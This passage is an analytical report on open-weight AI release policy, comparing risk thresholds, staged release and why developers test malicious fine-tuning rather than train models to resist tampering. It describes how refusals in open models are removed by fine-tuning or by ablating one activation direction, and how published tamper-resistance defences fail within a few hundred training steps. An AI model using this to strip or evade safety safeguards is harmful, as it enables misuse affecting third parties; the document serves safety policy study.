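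The stricter rule also fails if even one capable developer ignores it. Once that developer publishes a more dangerous model, the baseline rises for everyone else, so the least cautious developer has a lot of influence over what the cautious ones may publish. Under DeepSeek's tiers, for example, a rival's release can move an unreleased DeepSeek model from L2 to L1 without any change to the model.

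### Restraint by a single developer

The argument from marginal risk still stands for a single decision. In the example, a developer that withheld the sixth model would lose users and prestige to prevent two additional people from succeeding, and only until a competitor published something similar. The reasoning goes wrong when every developer uses it, because each one treats the others' releases as fixed and then adds to them.

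A fixed limit avoids this but works well only if most of the leading developers keep to it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses a similar problem in a clause that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. If another company releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself. To avoid a race to the bottom, it must, among other conditions, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information that supports this claim. How far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore still depends on its least careful competitor.

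The clause also suits hosted models better than open ones. The provider of a hosted model can run slightly stricter classifiers than its rival, but the developer of an open model can often only choose whether to publish the weights.

### Red lines in the November 2026 framework

Fixed limits are also hard to define. Tse and colleagues' framework from November 2026 sets no numerical limits of its own. It adopts "red lines" (unacceptable outcomes) and "yellow lines" (early warnings) from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek's policy also refers to that earlier framework.

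Tse and colleagues then adjust those thresholds for open weights by considering both how much risk a release creates and how well society could withstand the harm. The risk depends on where people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, and what it enables them to do. Because a developer can't monitor downloaded copies, an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one.

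The outcome places a model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model's full weights, but only if the risk is also acceptable for modified versions, including those fine-tuned for harm. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release. A red model stays unpublished until the developer has re-evaluated it.

The framework's zones differ from DeepSeek's tiers because they depend on the harm a model could do, so a model doesn't become green because a competitor published a more dangerous one. The framework also treats worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing weights. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention such tests.

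But the fixed and relative approaches overlap. DeepSeek's red-line analysis for L2 and L3 models is an absolute test, at least in principle. Tse and colleagues use relative comparisons to decide how much testing a model needs, recommending the most intensive evaluation for models that exceed the closed frontier and lighter measures for those well below it. That saves effort, but the closed frontier moves quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in hacking in September 2026, so an open model could now be well below the frontier and still do serious damage. A developer that gave such a model only a simplified evaluation might not discover that it had crossed a red line.

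The limits can also move. Tse and colleagues say the same ability can be above or below the threshold depending on how resilient society is when the model is released. This is reasonable, since better defences reduce harm, but it also lets developers argue that society can cope with a bit more each time, and without numbers it is hard to prove them wrong. The same vagueness could allow the increases in the example. Özcan and colleagues want decisions about openness to depend on demonstrated safety instead of precedent, but a developer can only demonstrate safety against a specified standard.

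### Counting the total

A developer can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the same baseline. In the example, the sixth model adds two people compared with the fifth but 12 compared with a search engine. DeepSeek plans to record both figures in some form, since 程 lists five things it documents for each risk, namely severity, likelihood, marginal contribution, cumulative contribution, and uncertainty and its sources. Tse and colleagues ask developers to review periodically whether the overall trend in abilities should change the threshold for release.

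Recording the total is clearly better than looking only at the latest increase, but it doesn't stop a release unless the company also sets a maximum. The accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't give one.

The total is also hard to measure. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands of open-weight models with different designs, that new ones appear constantly, and that testing each one after tampering takes a lot of computing power. A developer can reduce the work by testing only the strongest few models in each risk area, but it could still miss a version that someone else has fine-tuned to be much more dangerous than the original.

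### What defenders gain

Total risk can stay level even as models improve, if defences improve as fast. In the example, if companies that sell DNA got better at screening orders and this stopped two people for every release, the number who succeed would stay at 20. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low in this way.

Open models can contribute to those defences, as Moonshot argued when it announced K3.1 Pro. The possible gains are large in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its hosted model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. But defenders have to install a fix on every affected system, and an attacker can exploit any one they miss. For reasons like this, Thinking Machines considers the net effect of open weights on security uncertain. The case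 is weaker for biology, because few defenders can respond to a new pathogen as fast as a programmer can fix a bug.

Developers should also compare the benefits of a release with those of models already public. If an equally capable model is already public, defenders already have access to it, so a new one gives them little more in that field. A developer that counts only the risk its model adds can't fairly count the whole value of open-weight AI as the benefit. The new model may still have advantages, such as better support for a neglected language or a lower running cost, though a lower running cost also helps attackers.

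### Releasing in stages

Staged release gives defenders some of a model's benefits before attackers get the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, and Thinking Machines describes a longer sequence. In that sequence, a small group of defenders first uses the model through a hosted service to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted groups can then fine-tune it on the provider's machines, and vetted safety researchers can examine its internals. The public gets monitored access next, and the developer releases the weights last, if at all.

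Hosted fine-tuning is a useful intermediate step because customers can adapt the model with their own data while the provider keeps the weights. This meets many of the needs that lead businesses to want open weights, though not the need to keep confidential data in-house. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, but the provider can monitor for it and cut off users who misuse the model.

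Releasing a model in stages helps the argument from marginal risk mainly by providing better evidence. Before release, a developer has only test scores to compare. During a hosted period, it can see what people try to do with the model, and outsiders can check the developer's claims. The stages have to last long enough for that. Moonshot planned no more than 11 days between K3's launch and the publication of its weights. The institutes found that K3's safeguards did not prevent offensive hacking, but their results came out with four days left, which was not much time to do anything about the problem.

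Thinking Machines says that a model's progress through the stages of release should depend on evidence and need not end with open weights. When it described this approach in July 2026, it had not decided what evidence should move a model to the next stage or what should stop it, but it promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. Without such conditions, a staged release gives defenders time to prepare but does not limit how dangerous the published weights can be.

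## Why developers measured tampering risk instead of training resistance

Staged releases and comparisons with rival models both depend on measuring what a model can do, but they don't make the weights harder to alter. In 2025, most developers reported neither measuring tampering risk nor training models to resist tampering, so OpenAI's test of gpt-oss does not show that developers as a group chose measurement over resistance.

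### What developers reported

Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical reports and model cards of popular open-weight models. They chose the most downloaded model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 15 October 2025, counting only organisations that had released general-purpose models that year.

| Safeguard | Families that mention it, out of 10 | Which ones |
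|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | Qwen3, Gemma 3, gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | gpt-oss |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 | None |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | None |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 | None |

Developers therefore reported neither tampering tests nor tamper-resistant training for nine of the ten families. For four of the nine, including DeepSeek's R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, they reported none of the measures in the table. The count for training data is generous because Alibaba and Google gave the subject only one to three sentences, and some of the longer passages describe safety fine-tuning late in training, which is much easier to undo than filtering before pretraining.

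Casper and colleagues caution that a safeguard missing from a report may still exist. Developers might not use these methods, might use them without saying so, or might lack methods that work. Tests by Hossain and colleagues make secret use unlikely, at least for refusals, because at least one attack succeeded against each of the 16 tested models that had no publicly added defence. If a developer had secretly trained any of these models to resist tampering, the training did not work.

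Testing has become more common since the survey. Thinking Machines and the developers of Apertus tested copies of their models with the refusals removed, and Meta's 2026 framework provides for tests on retrained copies. Other developers have tried to remove dangerous abilities. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of K3.1 Pro's later training, and the Chinese company Tencent took a similar approach with Hy4 in November 2026. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that Tencent removed material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing. InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026) adds that Tencent's own testers found no sign of increased risk, and that the company planned to publish the weights later with a safety test report. Neither article mentions tests on retrained copies.

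A search of release documents and news coverage for gpt-oss, Inkling, K3.1 Pro, Hy4 and Muse Spark Open found no claim of tamper-resistant training. Meta came closest, saying it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because of the open weights. That could mean training meant to survive fine-tuning, or just more refusal training.

### What developers have said

OpenAI's researchers treat tamper resistance as future work. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers would probably need new ways to stop users from training models for certain tasks, and cited TAR and three other defences as examples. TAR had been public for a year by then, but they evidently didn't consider it ready, and they don't report trying it on gpt-oss. The mitigation that METR proposed and OpenAI did not adopt might have been a defence of this kind, but neither organisation has identified it.

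Wallace and colleagues explain more clearly why they measured tampering risk. Besides the weakness of refusal tests, they point out that OpenAI can do little about misuse once the weights are public, so it put more emphasis than in earlier releases on how much the model would add to existing abilities.

Thinking Machines wrote that refusal behaviour "cannot be treated as a durable safeguard" for an open-weight release, so it tested Inkling without refusals. In its account of the release, the company didn't discuss the alternative of trying to make refusals durable. Besides filtering, it is interested in whether interventions after pretraining could reduce dangerous abilities, and it expects to need a different approach as its models get closer to the frontier.

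Neither company has said that it considered and rejected tamper-resistant training. Any further reasons must be inferred from developers' actions and incentives.

### Weak defences at a high price

The most obvious reason is that defences against tampering didn't last. In independent tests, the best ones held for a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Developers routinely add refusal training even though they know attackers can remove it, because it makes the model behave acceptably for the great majority of users, who never try to remove it. Tamper-resistant training, by contrast, is worth adding mainly if it stops attackers, though preventing accidental damage is a smaller benefit.

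For a large company, the main obstacle is probably the loss of general ability rather than computing, since TAR needs little compute compared with pretraining. TAR lowered MMLU scores by more than ten points on average, while only 0.7 points separated K3.1 Pro from Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The tests differ, but a developer competing over such small margins won't give up ten points on any major benchmark for a defence that may fail within minutes. CRL avoided that loss but did nothing against deliberate attacks.

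The weakness of existing defences is the best-supported of the inferred reasons, but it may also be partly a result of companies neglecting them. Casper and colleagues say private companies have limited incentives to research robust safeguards for open models. They call the work a high-risk investment with limited reward, because any safeguard will resist only so much tampering. The published defences come mostly from academic teams working on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they might be better if a company had spent as much on them as OpenAI spent on malicious fine-tuning.

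### Customers who want to change the model

People choose open models partly because they can change them. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic face competition from cheaper Chinese models that customers can host and customise themselves. Thinking Machines, which runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, presents Inkling as a model that anyone can "own, run, and customize". A model that resists retraining is less attractive to these customers if the resistance interferes with their own work.

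How often training resistance would obstruct legitimate fine-tuning depends on the subject. Tamirisa and colleagues' biology-protected model could still learn economics, so an accountancy firm might never notice the defence. The problem is much greater when legitimate work resembles the work the developer wants to prevent. Thinking Machines gives the example of the team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The team fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and a model trained to resist learning about vulnerabilities would have been of little use to them. OpenAI also made its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and resistance to changes in how the model handles harmful requests might have made that harder.

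Safety research also depends on the freedom to study and modify open weights. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. They found, for instance, that removing a single direction from a model's internal activations can stop it refusing. A defence that blocked such experiments would make its own weaknesses harder to find.

Data filtering causes less conflict with customers than training a model to resist tampering. A security firm that needs the material missing from K3.1 Pro can fine-tune the model on it, although a criminal can do the same. Filtering therefore suits a developer that wants to make the released model less dangerous without restricting what customers do with it. This may help explain why developers have filtered data but not trained resistance, though no developer has given it as a reason. No defence has yet been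 strong enough to make developers choose between resisting tampering and letting customers fine-tune. If one were, a developer could lock the public weights and offer vetted customers an unlocked copy through a hosted service. That would work for many businesses, but not for those that want open weights so they can keep confidential data on their own machines.

### Why testing came first

Developers have to tamper with a model to prove that it resists tampering, so they need a test whether or not they train the model to resist. They can apply most tamper-resistance methods after pretraining, which lets them see the test results before deciding whether to use one.

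For gpt-oss and Inkling, the tampering test results seemed to make further protection unnecessary. OpenAI judged its retrained model to be below High, and Thinking Machines found no new uplift in its altered copies. This is a good explanation for those two releases, but not for the nine families without a reported tampering test, because their developers published no evidence of how dangerous an altered copy would be.

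Low danger also explains developers' choices in 2026 less well. If it had been the only reason for not training resistance, more capable models such as K3.1 Pro and Muse Wonder should have led someone to try it. Moonshot turned to filtering instead, and Meta kept Muse Wonder closed.

A company that publicly claims its model resists retraining also risks its reputation, because outsiders can download the weights and try to break the defence, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's worst-case scores in the same way, because OpenAI kept the retrained weights private. There is no evidence that this risk influenced any release, but it gives a cautious company another reason to publish test scores instead of promising resistance.

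Such promises are harder to assess because there is no standard test. Researchers measure an attack by the training steps, tokens, computing power or effort it takes, and a defence that looks strong on one measure can look weak on another. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may miss dangerous abilities or be tempted to add superficial safeguards that do well only on the chosen evaluation.

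### Competition and delay

A developer that spends months on tamper resistance pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to potential victims who aren't its customers. A rival that skips the work can release its model sooner. Özcan and colleagues observed in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could do minimal evaluation and publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework did not commit Meta to publishing one.

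Despite competition, developers still do some expensive safety work. OpenAI used its own specialists and training systems to make gpt-oss more dangerous, and Moonshot trained and compared two builds of K3.1 Pro. Anthropic, a closed developer, postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, according to 刘's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies seem willing to accept some delay when they expect a clear benefit. Competition therefore probably matters most in combination with the weak results, because a company under pressure will drop the expensive work that is least likely to succeed.

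### What the EU code requires

Legal and company rules might also have led developers to measure tampering risk, since many of these rules concern risk assessment. The EU's AI Act is the most important example. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers only models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones.

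The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) exempted open-source models only from the transparency part, and only if they did not pose systemic risk. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the final safety chapter's drafters said they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer that signs up to the chapter has to go through these steps before putting a covered model on the market:

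1. Identify the systemic risks the model could create.
2. Analyse each risk, using model evaluations and other information, such as the capabilities of models already available.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safety or security measures and repeat the assessment.

The developer must therefore mitigate risk as well as measure it. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces a separate commitment to "appropriate safety mitigations along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories also accept that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art measures, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

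Signatories to the code have some choice of mitigation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists refusal training and phased access among the code's examples, and METR (2025) includes training-data filtering and staged access in a sample framework based on the code. Refusal training is a poor choice for open weights, and it is hard to defend under the code's principles because signatories agree to keep assessing whether their mitigations work. Özcan and colleagues read the code as encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, since they can do little monitoring afterwards. Tamper-resistant training would be one such safeguard if it worked.

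The code is unlikely to explain what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released the model, and the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026. The safety chapter may not have covered gpt-oss, because the Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. Even at full speed, which real training runs don't reach, the 2.1 million chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The law may matter more for larger models and for releases since August 2026.

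Webster writes that the Chinese government encourages open models while placing equal emphasis on security, and that by August 2026 it had not decided how to balance the two. Companies there have reason to show restraint but no clear instructions on how to do it.

Company policies also go beyond measurement. Meta's framework requires safeguards that withstand realistic attackers, and DeepSeek's policy gives priority to mitigations that keep working after release. DeepSeek's commitment to its policy is uncertain. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026), in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December 2026, the day after it was published, though that doesn't necessarily mean the company has abandoned the policy. Rules that require mitigations can't explain why developers only measured. At most, they let developers choose other mitigations.

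### When a model fails the test

OpenAI's test of a privately retrained copy of gpt-oss helped protect people only because a bad result could have stopped the release. The retraining did not make the published weights safer. If a model fails such a test and its developer has no durable safeguard, the developer can keep the weights private or try to remove the dangerous ability. Otherwise it would be knowingly publishing a dangerous model.

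Removing an ability is difficult, and OpenAI had some experience of this with gpt-oss. In pretraining, OpenAI filtered out harmful documents and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, a reduction it had not made for the hosted model o4-mini. When Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. They suggest that putting the biology data back might not quickly help an attacker much. But if halving the data made so little difference, a developer can't count on a similar cut to fix a model that fails. The two models differed in other ways, so this is only rough evidence. Moonshot's filter removed only about a sixth of K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking ability.

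Keeping the weights private is much more reliable, but it gives up the benefits of open release. It also depends on the developer accepting the result of its own test. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong motive to conclude that the model passed, especially if outsiders don't know what score would count as failure, as with OpenAI's High threshold.

Even an honest developer will sometimes misjudge a model's risk. Suppose a worst-case test has a 5 per cent chance of clearing a model that is too dangerous to publish. If developers tested 20 such models and the errors were independent, the chance of clearing at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The developer couldn't recall that model once it was published. A durable safeguard would still hinder an attacker after the test had failed, a backup that measurement alone doesn't provide. Measurement also doesn't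 help a hospital or law firm that accidentally weakens a model's refusals.

The main counterargument is that a weak safeguard could make release decisions worse. A developer might publish a dangerous model because its defence had survived 500 steps of fine-tuning, and an attacker would then only have to train for longer. Refusing to publish would protect people far better. This is a convincing reason not to rely on today's defences when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't justify neglecting research on better ones, because measuring tampering risk protects people only if the developer then keeps the weights private. As models improve, more of them will fail the tests, and developers that rely on measurement will have to withhold their most capable models or accept more risk.

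There may be no better option. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can build in enough resistance to tampering to create a meaningful barrier to misuse. But a serious attempt to find out would require large models, and the companies that have them have so far not published such an attempt.

### What researchers want developers to fund

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, only a few of which concern tamper-resistant training. They want methods that resist a wider range of attacks, and models that can't use dangerous information even when someone puts it in the prompt. They also ask how well data filtering works for different harms and languages, and which kinds of tampering a worst-case test should include. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly combines training-data curation, tamper-resistant unlearning and evaluation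 under malicious fine-tuning. Both therefore treat measuring tampering risk and building resistance to it as work to do together.

Some of the other problems concern alternatives to fully open or fully closed weights. In a split deployment, users run part of a model on their own machines while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. This could be a useful stage before full release because the developer keeps some control. But it is slow, because the two parts must exchange data for every token, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the layers on the server. Developers could also encrypt a model so that it runs only on inputs they have approved, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

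Another proposal, "proof of training", would let a developer use cryptography to show that it left out certain data or applied a particular safety method, without publishing the data. Outsiders could then check claims about filtering that they now have to trust. Producing such a proof for a large model is still far too expensive, and the proof would show that the developer had used a method but not that the method worked.

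Much easier changes would help too. Casper and colleagues ask developers to publish their safety methods and evaluations as well as their weights. They also criticise some major open-weight developers for not consistently protecting good-faith safety researchers from legal action. Consistent protection would require no scientific breakthrough and would make it easier for independent teams to test claims of resistance.

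Wallace and colleagues also want broader investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats. These defences would help against every model, including those already public. But they have to come largely from governments and other industries, so a developer can't treat them as a substitute for making its own model safer.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, but they lead to different predictions about what developers will do next.

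| If the main obstacle is | Developers will probably |
|---|---|
| Defences that don't last | Adopt one soon after an independent team confirms that it survives a large attack budget |
| Loss of general ability | Adopt a durable defence only when it costs no more than a point or two on major benchmarks |
| Customers' need to customise | Use a good defence for weapons biology but avoid it for hacking |
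| Low measured danger | Show little interest until a model fails a worst-case test, then invest quickly |
| Competition | Delay even when a good defence exists, until rivals adopt it too |
| Weak legal pressure | Act when regulators begin asking what happens to safeguards after fine-tuning |

Developers could provide some of this evidence now. If Meta or OpenAI applied the best available defence to a large model and reported that it failed, that would strongly support the first explanation. If the defence lasted but the company still left it out of the release, drawbacks for customers or reduced performance would be a more likely reason.

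A valuable model that failed its worst-case test would be more revealing, because the developer would have to give something up. A search found no public account of a developer cancelling an open-weight release for this reason. Muse Wonder is the closest case, but Meta cited performance as well as security and has not said that the model failed such a test.

The developer's reasons would be clearer if it published the failed score and explained what it did next. If it kept the weights private while funding large-scale work on resistance, that would suggest it had not done so earlier mainly because the danger was low. If it filtered the data and then repeated the full fine-tuning attack, it would be treating filtering as a serious alternative to resistance. Filtering without repeating the attack would suggest that it mainly wanted a lower score on the released version. If it raised the threshold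 and published the weights soon after a rival's release, competition would be the most likely explanation.
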